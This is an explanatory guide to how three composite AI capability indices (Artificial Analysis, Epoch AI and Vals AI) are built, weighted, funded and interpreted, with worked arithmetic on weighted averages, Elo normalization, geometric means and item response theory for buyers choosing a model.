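# How to read composite AI capability indices when choosing a model

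## What a composite capability index is and who publishes one

A composite capability index is one number that summarizes how well an AI model does on several different tests. Most of the models are large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer written requests and increasingly use software tools to carry out long tasks. On November 25, 2026, the *Vals Index*, a ranking by the model-testing company Vals AI, listed 43 models, including four versions of Google's Gemini 4. The cheapest cost $0.07 per test to run and the most expensive almost $25. Few companies can test every model on such a list, so buyers often start with an index and narrow their choices from there.

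### The basic terms

An index is built from benchmarks, each of which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, gives a model 66 tasks to do at the command line, and automatic tests pass or fail each one. A benchmark in an index is called a component, and its weight is its share of the index. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a component of two of the three indices below.

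A model needs other software around it to carry out tasks such as office work. This software is called the harness, and it includes the prompts, the tools, the memory and the limits on how long the model may work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a harness named Stirrup, which the company uses for a benchmark of office work called AA-Briefcase. Stirrup gives the model a tool for running code and at most 500 turns to finish the task, with no internet connection. Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they answer and therefore how much they cost. GPT-5.5 can earn different scores at medium and high effort, so a score is incomplete without its effort setting.

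A model's results also vary from one run to the next, so testers often repeat each task. They usually report pass@1, the share of all attempts that succeed. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks three times, which makes 198 attempts. A model that succeeds on 99 of them has a pass@1 of 50%.

A test suite can check a command-line job but not the quality of a market analysis, so testers use a model judge for work like that, meaning an AI model that grades another model's output. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, a judge decides whether each answer matches the reference answer. Judges can also compare two outputs and pick the better one. An Elo rating turns many such comparisons into a score, as in chess, and is meaningful only relative to other ratings. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis fixes GPT-5.5 at medium effort at 1000, so a score of 1200 is not a percentage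 but shows that a model did better than that baseline.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, such as GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Buyers can run such a model on their own machines, which matters to firms that cannot send their documents elsewhere.

### Three indices in late 2026

Artificial Analysis publishes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which it describes as a "synthesis of overall language model intelligence." Version 5.0.1, current in November 2026, has nine components in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The index is mostly text and mostly English, and the company scores speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately. Artificial Analysis began in 2023 as a side project. Micah Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant and found that almost nobody independent was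 comparing models on quality, speed and cost together, as he and his co-founder George Cameron recounted on Latent Space's podcast *Artificial Analysis* (2026).

The company runs every test itself. Hill-Smith explained on the podcast that developers all prompt their models differently, and that prompting can decide which model wins when rivals are a few points apart. For example, he said that when Google launched Gemini 1.0 Ultra, it wrote 32 worked examples for every topic in a well-known knowledge test to get a score above GPT-4's. Running everything in-house removes that problem, but it also makes one company's choices about prompts and harnesses part of every score.

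Artificial Analysis also publishes six indices for particular lines of work, including law, finance and healthcare. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* shows that these mostly reuse the general index's benchmarks with different weights.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, is designed to compare models released years apart, even when the older models' tests are far too easy for the newer ones. Its publisher, Epoch AI, is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. It likens the index to an IQ test, meant to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks rather than skill at any one. In June 2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

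Epoch runs only some of the tests itself. It takes other scores from independent leaderboards and developers' own reports, and it needs at least four benchmark results to rate a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about a fifth, and used a statistical model to handle the missing ones. Epoch acknowledges that developers may report only their flattering results. To counter this, it includes its own runs and scores from outside leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. That should reduce the bias, though Epoch does not claim to have removed it.

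Vals AI, the third publisher, describes its Vals Index as a measure of "AI's potential economic impact." Version 2.2, from October 2026, has eight components covering finance, coding, legal and tax work, and Vals weights each of the four fields by its share of US economic output. Vals runs the tests itself. Six of the eight benchmarks are private, and for its private benchmarks the company keeps a held-out test set of tasks that developers never see and so cannot train on. It also lists the cost next to each score. On November 25, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 70.06% at $17.94 per test, and Gemini 4 Neon came third with 69.23% at $7.40.

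Claude Fable 5.2 thus scored 174 on one scale and 70.06% on another in the same month, and neither score can be converted into the other. Earlier efforts to run many models through many tests include HELM, from Percy Liang's group at Stanford, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models.

### Who pays, and what else the publishers sell

All three publishers do business with companies that build AI models. They are fairly open about it, and each has a statement on independence.

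Artificial Analysis publishes its rankings for free and sells subscriptions and services. Its *Access the world's leading insights on AI* offers a subscription at $417 a month per seat and a plan for large organizations that adds strategy advice and custom benchmarking. On the podcast, the founders said their customers are enterprises that need help choosing and AI companies that want private tests of what they have built. In 2025 the company also sold a service named AI Launch Support. Its *State of AI Q3 2025* (2025) promised buyers of that service performance metrics, brand assets and "independent validation," although the buyers were paying for that validation.

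Under company policy, providers cannot pay for results, changes of method or a place on the site. The company backs this up with what the founders call a mystery shopper policy. A developer that gives testers early access could in principle serve them a better model than the public gets, so Artificial Analysis opens accounts under other names and runs the tests again. Hill-Smith said that no developer had ever objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors can't cheat. Retesting guards against one kind of manipulation, but it doesn't address the fact that some of the ranked companies may also be clients.

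Artificial Analysis's investors also bear on its independence. It names among its backers Andrew Ng, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, and Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI, discloses his stake. Another backer, Shawn Wang, known as swyx, conducted the podcast interview, so the founders were describing their independence to one of their own investors. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced an alliance to improve tests of cyber defense, with Vercel, IBM, NVIDIA and Collinear AI as its first partners. The partners contribute benchmarks, and IBM and NVIDIA also release their own models.

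Epoch AI is funded mainly by donations. According to its *Our funding* page, the largest donor is the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which has granted it about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The page also lists collaborations and consultations with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, all of which have models in the rankings. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, and two of the paper's five authors work there. OpenAI supported the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Ho and colleagues used to fit their scale.

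Epoch AI says that the index is its own independent product, to which it holds full rights. When it considers a partner, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything publishable. It also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio. This small general stake in the industry gives Epoch little reason to prefer one developer's model to another's. Its contracts with particular developers are the greater concern, and they are on the public list.

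Vals is a venture-backed company. Its co-founder Rayan Krishnan announced in *Series A* (2026) that it had raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation, in a round led by the investment firm a16z. It sells Vals Smith, a tool that builds a coding benchmark from a customer's own code. *Announcing Our Investment in Vals*, by the earlier investor 8VC, says developers use Vals to see where their models stand and enterprises use it to decide what to deploy.

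Vals AI's *Methodology* describes private validation sets in addition to the secret test sets. The company licenses the validation sets to other firms for internal use and says they correlate with the test sets. The test questions stay secret, but a model developer with a license can tune its model on similar questions, which gives it an advantage over rivals without one.

a16z's partners compare Vals to Moody's and S&P, the agencies that rate bonds. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Investing in Vals*, mean this as praise: every market needs a scorekeeper that does not belong to the sellers. The comparison fits better than they may have intended. The companies that issue bonds are the ones that pay Moody's and S&P to rate them, and after the financial crisis of 2008 many critics blamed that arrangement for ratings that were far too kind.

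The commercial pressure on publishers is strong and growing, though there is no evidence here that anyone has bought a score. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena, which ranks models by ordinary users' votes, had reached $100 million in annualized revenue from selling evaluations by June 2026.

### The buyer's question

A buyer is anyone who has to pick a model for a particular job, such as a law firm that wants first drafts of contracts or a bank that wants its filings summarized. Buyers need to know how often a model will produce work they accept in their own setup, what it will cost, and what kinds of failures to expect.

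"My setup" means the buyer's harness, effort setting and documents, which will differ from the publisher's. "Work I accept" refers to an acceptance rate, the share of outputs that the buyer's reviewers would use without redoing the work. The cost includes those reviewers' hours as well as the bill for the model. Failures also differ in severity, since a draft that stops halfway through is a nuisance, while one that cites an invented court case may go unnoticed until the other side's lawyers look it up.

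An index measures which model does better on average across the publisher's tasks, in the publisher's harness. A model can lead on that average and still do poorly on a particular component. Claude Fable 5.2 stood first on the Vals Index in November 2026 with 70.06%, yet it scored 5.0% on one of the index's two legal components. Gemini 4 Argon, sixth overall, scored 27.1% on that same component. A law firm that read the 70% as a forecast of how many drafts it could use would expect far too many, and one that wanted the strongest model on that test would have done better with Gemini 4 Argon than with Claude Fable 5.2.

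Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index "may not apply directly to every use case," but says it is confident that the index compares models more usefully than "any other metric in existence today." Both statements can be true. A broad average of tests that one team has run in one way may well be the best single number for comparing models in general, but it can still be a poor guide to how well a model will handle one firm's contracts. The company's home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, ignores this distinction when it invites readers to find the best model "for your use case."

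Vals calls its own weighting by economic output a "vast oversimplification," though a useful proxy. Epoch warns that a highly specialized model may score low on its index despite being very capable in its own field. This is the most specific of the three caveats, and the most troublesome for a buyer who needs a model for one narrow job.

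## How test scores become a weighted average

Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average. It scores a model from 0 to 100 on each component, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. Before doing this simple arithmetic, the company has to make the harder decisions of how to put very different test results on one scale and how much each should count.

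### The nine components

In version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis divides each category's 25% among two or three components:

| Category | Component | Weight | Tasks | Runs of each task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 (office projects) | 15% | 91 | 1 | Elo rating |
| | AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business apps) | 5% | 657 | 1 | Share of objectives completed, or zero after breaking a guardrail |
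| | GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 5% | 100 | 5 | All-pass rate |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 15% | 132 | 3 | Weighted share of criteria met, or zero after failing a blocking check |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line jobs) | 10% | 66 | 3 | pass@1 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research workflows) | 15% | 70 | 3 | pass@1 |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics problems) | 10% | 40 | 5 | pass@1 |
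| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (factual questions) | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | Accuracy (10%) and non-hallucination rate (5%) |
| | HLE-Diamond (hard academic questions) | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | pass@1 |

Some scoring rules are much stricter than others. GDP.pdf uses an all-pass rate, which is the share of attempts that satisfy every criterion on a grading list. It has 1,275 criteria for its 100 tasks, or about 13 per task, so a model that meets 12 of 13 gets no credit for that attempt. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit, so a model that completes half of a task's objectives gets half the marks. But the model loses all of them if it breaks a guardrail, a condition that holds at the start and must still hold at the end. A score of 30% can therefore mean quite different things on these two tests, but Artificial Analysis still adds the percentages together.

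Giving four categories equal weight is a choice. The standard manual for composite indices, the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), was written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for people who rank countries on things like technology or competitiveness. The handbook says that "weights are essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them, and that equal weights are still weights. It also warns that weighting groups equally gives different results from weighting the items inside them equally. If Artificial Analysis had weighted its nine components equally, each would count for 11.1%. Knowledge work, with three components, would make up a third of the index, and GDP.pdf would count for more than twice as much as it does now.

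### Putting unlike scores on one scale

Seven of the nine components produce a percentage of full marks, which can go straight into the average. AA-Omniscience and AA-Briefcase need more work.

On AA-Omniscience, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer. Its accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly. Its hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining. Because a lower hallucination rate is better, Artificial Analysis subtracts it from 1 before including it in the index.

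The two figures interact, so a model can raise its accuracy by guessing and still lose index points. Leaving partly correct answers aside, a model that gets 1,500 of the 3,000 questions right, gets 750 wrong and declines 750 has an accuracy of 50%, worth 5 index points, and a hallucination rate of 50%, worth 2.5. If it instead guesses on the 750 questions it declined and gets a third of them right, its accuracy rises to 58.3%, which adds 0.8 points, but its hallucination rate rises to 100%, which removes 2.5. The net loss of about 1.7 points is presumably intended to discourage guessing.

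Suppose a better model knows the answers to all 750 of those questions. Its accuracy rises to 75%, which adds 2.5 points. It still misses the 750 questions it already got wrong, and because those are now its only misses, its hallucination rate rises to 100%, which subtracts 2.5 points. The model gives 750 more correct answers and no new wrong ones, but its index score is unchanged. This is an extreme case, but it is a good reason to look at accuracy and the hallucination rate separately.

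AA-Briefcase has a different problem, because an Elo rating is not a share of anything. Model judges compare two submissions for the same task, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. A third rating comes from a checklist: the company compares how two models did on the same pass-or-fail criteria and treats the result as another match. Artificial Analysis combines all three into one Elo rating and converts it with this formula:

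clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

"Clamp" means that any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1, so an Elo of 500 or less scores 0 and an Elo of 2500 or more scores 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort, the baseline with an Elo of 1000, scores 0.25, which gives it 3.75 of the 15 available index points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest Elo, 1812, when version 5 came out in October 2026. That converts to 0.656, or 9.8 index points.

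The OECD handbook calls this conversion min-max normalization. It subtracts the minimum from each score, then divides by the range. The minimum and maximum are usually the worst and best results in the data, so one extreme result can stretch the whole scale. Artificial Analysis avoids this by using fixed endpoints, but the choice of endpoints acts as a second, less visible weight. With a range of 2,000, a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. With a range of 1,500, the same gain would add a full point, though the published weight would still be 15%. Artificial Analysis reserves the right to change these endpoints as models improve.

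The company also freezes the Elo rating used in a model's index score on the day it adds the model. Elo ratings are relative, so the company has to refit them whenever a new model brings new comparisons. GPT-5.5 stays at 1000, but other models' ratings can change. Without the freeze, a model's index score could fall because a competitor released a new model. However, the live rating on a model's page can drift away from the frozen one, so a buyer who uses the live rating may not be able to reproduce the published index score. Index scores for models added months apart also use ratings from different rounds of fitting.

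### Rebuilding one model's total

Raschka (2026) lists an index score and four category scores for each model in his gallery of model designs. He copies the index score from Artificial Analysis and calculates the category scores himself from the component results on the company's pages.

Each component's weight in its category score is its weight in the index divided by 25%. Coding is then 60% FrontierCode and 40% Terminal-Bench 4.0, and science is 60% Terminal-Bench-Science and 40% CritPt. Knowledge work is 60% AA-Briefcase, 20% AutomationBench-AA and 20% GDP.pdf.

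His example is Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. On November 2, 2026, under version 5.0 of the index, it scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 in the general category. Since the categories have equal weights, the total should be their plain average:

(40.6 + 18.9 + 13.0 + 31.7) / 4 = 26.05

The official total was 26.0. Rounding alone can explain a gap that small, but Raschka warns that the frozen Elo can cause larger ones and advises against reconstructing the total from his category scores. The total also depends on the effort setting. On Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page, under version 5.0.1, the model scores 26 at high effort and 23 at medium.

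The category scores are much more useful to a buyer than the overall score of 26. Mistral Large 4 scores about three times as high on the office tests as on the science tests. A company that wants help with spreadsheets and presentations could easily pass over this model because of its scores on physics and laboratory tasks that the company will never need.

### What one index point costs

To gain one index point by improving on a single component, a model must raise its score on that component by 1 divided by the component's weight. For a component with a weight of 10%, that is 10 percentage points.

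| Component | Weight | Gain needed for one index point | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 133 Elo points | Beating its former self in 68% of comparisons |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 6.7 percentage points | 9 more tasks out of 132 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 6.7 percentage points | 5 more tasks out of 70 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 10 percentage points | 7 more tasks out of 66 |
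| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 10 percentage points | 4 more problems out of 40 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 10 percentage points | 100 more questions out of 1,000 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 10 percentage points | 300 more questions out of 3,000 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | 20 percentage points | Declining on 300 questions instead of answering wrongly, at 50% accuracy |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 20 percentage points | 131 more tasks out of 657 |
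| GDP.pdf | 5% | 20 percentage points | 20 more tasks out of 100 |

The 68% figure for AA-Briefcase is based on the assumption that it uses the conventional Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means winning ten comparisons for every one lost.

The last column shows how unevenly individual tasks count. One CritPt physics problem, if the model solves it on every run, adds a quarter of a point to the index, as much as five GDP.pdf tasks, 25 HLE-Diamond questions, or about 33 AutomationBench-AA workflows. The difference comes from dividing each benchmark's fixed weight by its number of tasks, regardless of how useful the tasks are.

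Some index points depend more on a model's features than on its skill. HLE-Diamond has 272 questions that include an image. Models that cannot read images get only the text of those questions, but Artificial Analysis still grades them on all 1,000. A text-only model that failed every image question would miss out on 2.7 index points, nearly as much as the 3 points that Mistral Large 4 gained by moving from medium to high effort. That part of the gap between two models is irrelevant to a buyer who works only with text.

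### How strength in physics can hide weakness in document work

Two hypothetical models do equally well on every test except CritPt and GDP.pdf. Model A solves 70% of CritPt's physics problems and passes 10% of its attempts at GDP.pdf's document tasks. Model B solves 60% of the physics problems and passes 30% of the document attempts. Model A gets 7.0 points for physics and 0.5 for documents, while Model B gets 6.0 and 1.5. Both total 7.5, so their index scores are identical, but Model B gives a fully correct answer about a long document three times as often.

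The gaps between real models are large enough for this to matter. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, October 27, 2026) gives the best result on each component. GPT-6 Astra led on the 40 physics problems with 72% at high effort, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%, a difference worth 2.7 index points. The best GDP.pdf result, 33% from Muse Wonder Full, is worth 1.65 points. A model that failed every GDP.pdf document task would therefore trail the leader on that component by fewer index points than Kimi K3.1 Pro trails GPT-6 Astra on physics.

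GDP.pdf and AA-Briefcase are both office tests in the index, and a model that is bad with documents will probably lose points on both. But AA-Briefcase's judges pick the better of two submissions, and the winner can still contain an error that would make it fail under an all-pass rule. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best AA-Briefcase rating in October but not the best GDP.pdf score.

The OECD handbook calls this compensability, meaning that a surplus in one area makes up for a deficit in another. Every weighted sum has this property. The handbook concludes that the weights in such a sum are exchange rates between components, not measures of importance. If Terminal-Bench-Science has a weight of 15% and GDP.pdf has 5%, one percentage point on the science tasks makes up for three on the document tasks, whatever the scores are. Science doesn't necessarily matter three times as much to the final ranking,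 because that also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. If all the models scored between 30% and 33% on some component, it would barely affect the ranking even with a weight of 15%.

According to the handbook, if two indicators measure the same thing, it gets their combined weight. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science both require a model to work at the command line, and Artificial Analysis runs both in the same harness, mini-swe-agent. If the two tests mostly measured command-line skill, that skill would account for 25% of the index, as much as all of knowledge work.

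A high correlation between two indicators does not prove that one is redundant. The handbook gives the example of two measures of firms' readiness for electronic business, the share that use the internet and the share that have a website. Their correlation was 0.88 in 2003, but the handbook leaves open whether they should get less weight, since they may still capture different things. Similarly, a model that can fix a server may not be able to analyze genetic data, even if models that do one well usually do the other well too.

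### Other ways to combine the scores

The best-known alternative is the geometric mean, which for four scores is the fourth root of their product. For Mistral Large 4 this gives about 23.7, compared with 26.05 for the ordinary average. A model that scored 26.05 in all four categories would get 26.05 by either method, so the 2.3-point difference is a penalty for uneven scores.

In the handbook's more extreme example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another scores 6 on all of them. Both have an ordinary average of 6, but the first has a geometric mean of 2.14 and the second has a geometric mean of 6.

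The geometric mean also gives more weight to gains in weak categories. One more point in science, Mistral Large 4's weakest category, would raise its geometric mean by 0.44, while one more point in knowledge work, its strongest, would raise it by only 0.14. Either gain would raise the ordinary average by exactly 0.25. A developer whose ranking depended on a geometric mean would therefore have good reason to improve its model's weak categories. For models A and B, a geometric mean with the same weights would put B's total about 4% above A's.

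Fleming and Wallace (1986) made the classic case for summarizing computer benchmarks with the geometric mean in *How not to lie with statistics*. They objected to dividing each result by that of a reference machine and then taking the ordinary average of the ratios. The same problem arises with AI models. Suppose model C scores 60% on physics and 10% on documents, and model D scores 30% and 20%. With C as the reference, D's ratios are 0.5 for physics and 2 for documents, which average 1.25, so D looks 25% better than C. With D as the reference, C's ratios are 2 and 0.5, so C looks 25% better than D. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in both cases.

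This is a decisive objection to averaging ratios, but it does not apply to the Intelligence Index, because Artificial Analysis averages shares of full marks, not ratios to another model's score. It does apply to buyers who make their own spreadsheets, express every score as a percentage of the leader's and then average the column.

A geometric mean is zero if any one score is zero, however good the others are. Most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested on Terminal-Bench-Science scored under 10%, so zeros on the hardest tests are a real possibility, and a model with an AA-Briefcase Elo below 500 would get one automatically. The index would then need a rule for handling zeros, and the ranking at the bottom of the table would depend on that rule.

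The geometric mean is also harder to interpret. The ordinary average of pass rates is the share of tasks a model would be expected to complete if tasks arrived in proportion to the weights. That reading is only approximate for the Intelligence Index, because an Elo rating and a hallucination rate are not pass rates. But a buyer can still check whether the weights match the firm's work, such as whether a tenth of it is research-level physics, and the geometric mean allows no comparable check.

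Both kinds of average are power means, a family in which a single setting determines how much weak scores lower the result. Mazziotta and Pareto (2022) classify the ordinary average as compensatory and the geometric mean as only partly so. At the far end of the family is the minimum, which counts only the worst score. For Mistral Large 4 the minimum is 13.0, its science score. Choosing an office assistant by its science score would make no sense, but the minimum is more reasonable when a job needs several abilities at once. For example, a model that has to read a contract, calculate what is owed and draft the letter is only as useful as the weakest of those three abilities.

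All these formulas use the size of the differences between models, which rank-based methods ignore. The simplest rank-based method is the average rank, where each model gets its position on every component and the lowest average wins. The handbook notes that this protects against extreme results but loses information about levels. Artificial Analysis published October results for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on four of the nine components. Claude Opus 5.5 won by 4 points on FrontierCode and by 4 on HLE-Diamond. GPT-6 Astra won by 4 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and by 11 on CritPt, a physics benchmark. (All results were at maximum effort, except GPT-6 Astra's on CritPt, which was at high effort.) On these four components, the two models tie by rank, with two wins each, but GPT-6 Astra is 0.7 index points ahead by weighted average, entirely because of its large lead on CritPt.

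Another option is to score each model by its share of pairwise wins, which is how often it beats the other models across all the components. When every model takes every test, this produces the same order as the average rank, because a model with an average rank of r among N models wins (N − r) / (N − 1) of its comparisons, ties aside.

Another weakness of ranks is that the order of two models can depend on a third. On HLE-Diamond and CritPt alone, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each have one first place and one second, so they tie with an average rank of 1.5. GPT-6.1 Sol comes between them on CritPt with 69% and behind both on HLE-Diamond. Adding it leaves GPT-6 Astra's average at 1.5 but drops Claude Opus 5.5 to third on CritPt, which worsens its average to 2. This breaks the tie even though neither model has changed or been retested. Adding a model cannot change another model's weighted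 average of pass rates. It can change the Elo ratings from AA-Briefcase, but the freeze keeps those changes out of the index.

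## Indices that estimate one underlying ability

A weighted average works best when every model has taken the same tests, which is rarely possible for models released years apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis Progress Index instead assume that each model has one underlying ability and estimate it from whichever tests the model has taken.

### Item response theory

The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams. Suppose Ann scores 80% on an easy exam and Ben scores 60% on a hard one. The percentages alone don't show who is the better student. Item response theory estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and a stronger student has a better chance.

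The examiners need some overlap between the exams to place Ann and Ben on that scale. The blogger datamager explains this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which repeats a small set of questions whose difficulty the examiners already know. If this year's students do as well as last year's on the repeated questions but worse on the new ones, the new questions are harder and the students are just as good.

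Questions also differ in how sharply they separate strong students from weak ones. Almost all strong students and almost no weak ones might solve one algebra problem, while both groups might miss a badly worded question about equally often. The method measures this with a second number for each question, called its slope.

### Epoch's formula

Epoch AI applies the idea to AI models, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

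expected score = sigmoid(a × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. The sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1:

| Model's ability (C) | a × (C − D) | Expected score |
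|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0 | 50% |
| 162 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 164 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 166 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 190 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 192 | 3.2 | 96% |

Two extra index points add about five percentage points to the score in the middle of the curve and less than one near the top, where the score saturates. Near 50%, one index point adds about 25*a* percentage points, where *a* is the curve's slope parameter. In this example *a* is 0.1, so one index point adds about 2.5 percentage points.

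The formula can also estimate ability from a score. A model that scores 65% on this benchmark has an ability of about 166. Another model has no score on this benchmark but scored 30% on a second invented one, with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.2. Its ability is 170 + ln(0.3 / 0.7) / 0.2, which is also about 166. Under this formula, 30% on the harder benchmark indicates about the same ability as 65% on the easier one.

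Slopes vary a lot between real benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. When a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises by 20 percentage points on WeirdML (from 39% to 59%) and by 47 on ARC-AGI (from 25% to 72%).

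### Linking models that never took the same test

Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so Epoch estimates them together by looking for the values that best reproduce the scores it has. Three mathematics benchmarks from its 2025 data show how the links form. GSM8K has school-level word problems, OTIS Mock AIME has competition problems, and FrontierMath has problems that can challenge professional mathematicians.

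| Model | Index value in the 2025 fit | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98 | 17% | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | | 7% | 1% |
| o3 (high effort) | 144 | | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 150 | | 87% | 25% |

These figures from Epoch AI include no GSM8K score for GPT-5 and no FrontierMath score for Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 connects the first two tests, since it did very well on one and failed the other, and o3 and GPT-5 connect the last two. With enough models connecting tests in this way, Epoch can put Llama 2 7B and GPT-5 on one scale. If only a few models do, the estimated distance between old and new models depends on a handful of results.

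Ho and colleagues originally fitted the formula by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch publishes the average of those values as the model's index value, along with an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability. The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so noisier benchmarks have less influence.

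Nobody sets the weights by hand, unlike in the Intelligence Index, and the same benchmark can count more for one model than for another. A benchmark on which a model scores 98% barely affects that model's index value, but a consistent benchmark whose scores rise steeply with ability near the model's level affects it a lot.

The choice of benchmarks still matters. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, because their method treats each half as a separate test. They used benchmark averages because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, audits benchmarks question by question.

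### What goes into the fit

In September 2026 the index covered 59 benchmarks and 264 models, up from 41 benchmarks in June. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14.

For someone choosing among current models, the outside leaderboards are a bigger concern than developers' selective reporting. Ho and colleagues note that these leaderboards generally don't use the same harness for every model, so a small gap between two models may come from their test setups. Selective reporting matters less because most of those 14 benchmarks are old ones, such as GSM8K, that no longer separate the best models.

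Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index understates the gap between open-weight and proprietary models, and a buyer considering an open-weight model has more reason to test it on the firm's own work.

Epoch needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out benchmarks that report Elo ratings. AA-Briefcase would not qualify in its present form.

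Epoch also adjusts some scores before using them. A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice test with four options gets 25%, so Epoch rescales the results to make 25% count as zero, and a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. Epoch also corrects for known errors in benchmarks. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in Tiers 1–3, so Epoch treats 57% as the maximum, and GPT-5's raw score of 25% becomes 44%. The scores behind the index therefore may not match the percentages in a developer's announcement.

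Epoch AI says a model gets an index value only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after these adjustments. Scores outside that range are weak evidence of a model's ability. Under this rule, a new model may have no index value in its first weeks, when buyers are most interested in it, and a model can qualify on as little evidence as four scores in that range.

For each benchmark, Epoch takes the model's best score at any effort setting. This is a reasonable way to measure the upper end of what a model can do, but a buyer pays for one setting at a time. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 19% on FrontierMath at medium effort and 17% at high effort. Under the current rule, its medium score would count for FrontierMath even if it scored higher at high effort on every other benchmark, so the index may combine scores that no single setting achieves.

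The difference can be large when a buyer chooses a cheap setting. Epoch AI's 2025 data, which listed the settings separately, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 138 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. The corresponding scores on OTIS Mock AIME were 36% and 78%.

### Reading the scale

The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predicted scores. Stretching the whole scale would not change them either, provided that Epoch reduced the slopes to match. Epoch therefore has to fix the scale by convention. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Ho and colleagues' paper used a different convention, under which GPT-5 at high effort had an ability of 2.65.

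A gap in index points is easier to understand as time. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. At that pace, a model seven points behind the leader is about six months behind.

Scores for old models can change without new tests because Epoch refits all models and benchmarks together whenever it adds data. If a strong new model does unexpectedly badly on a benchmark, the benchmark's estimated difficulty may rise, which raises the estimated ability of older models that did well on it. In the 2025 data, o3 scored about 144 and o1 about 141. A later Epoch list has them at 147.1 and 142.7, though part of that rise may come from pooling effort settings. A buyer who compares two models should take both values from the same day's list.

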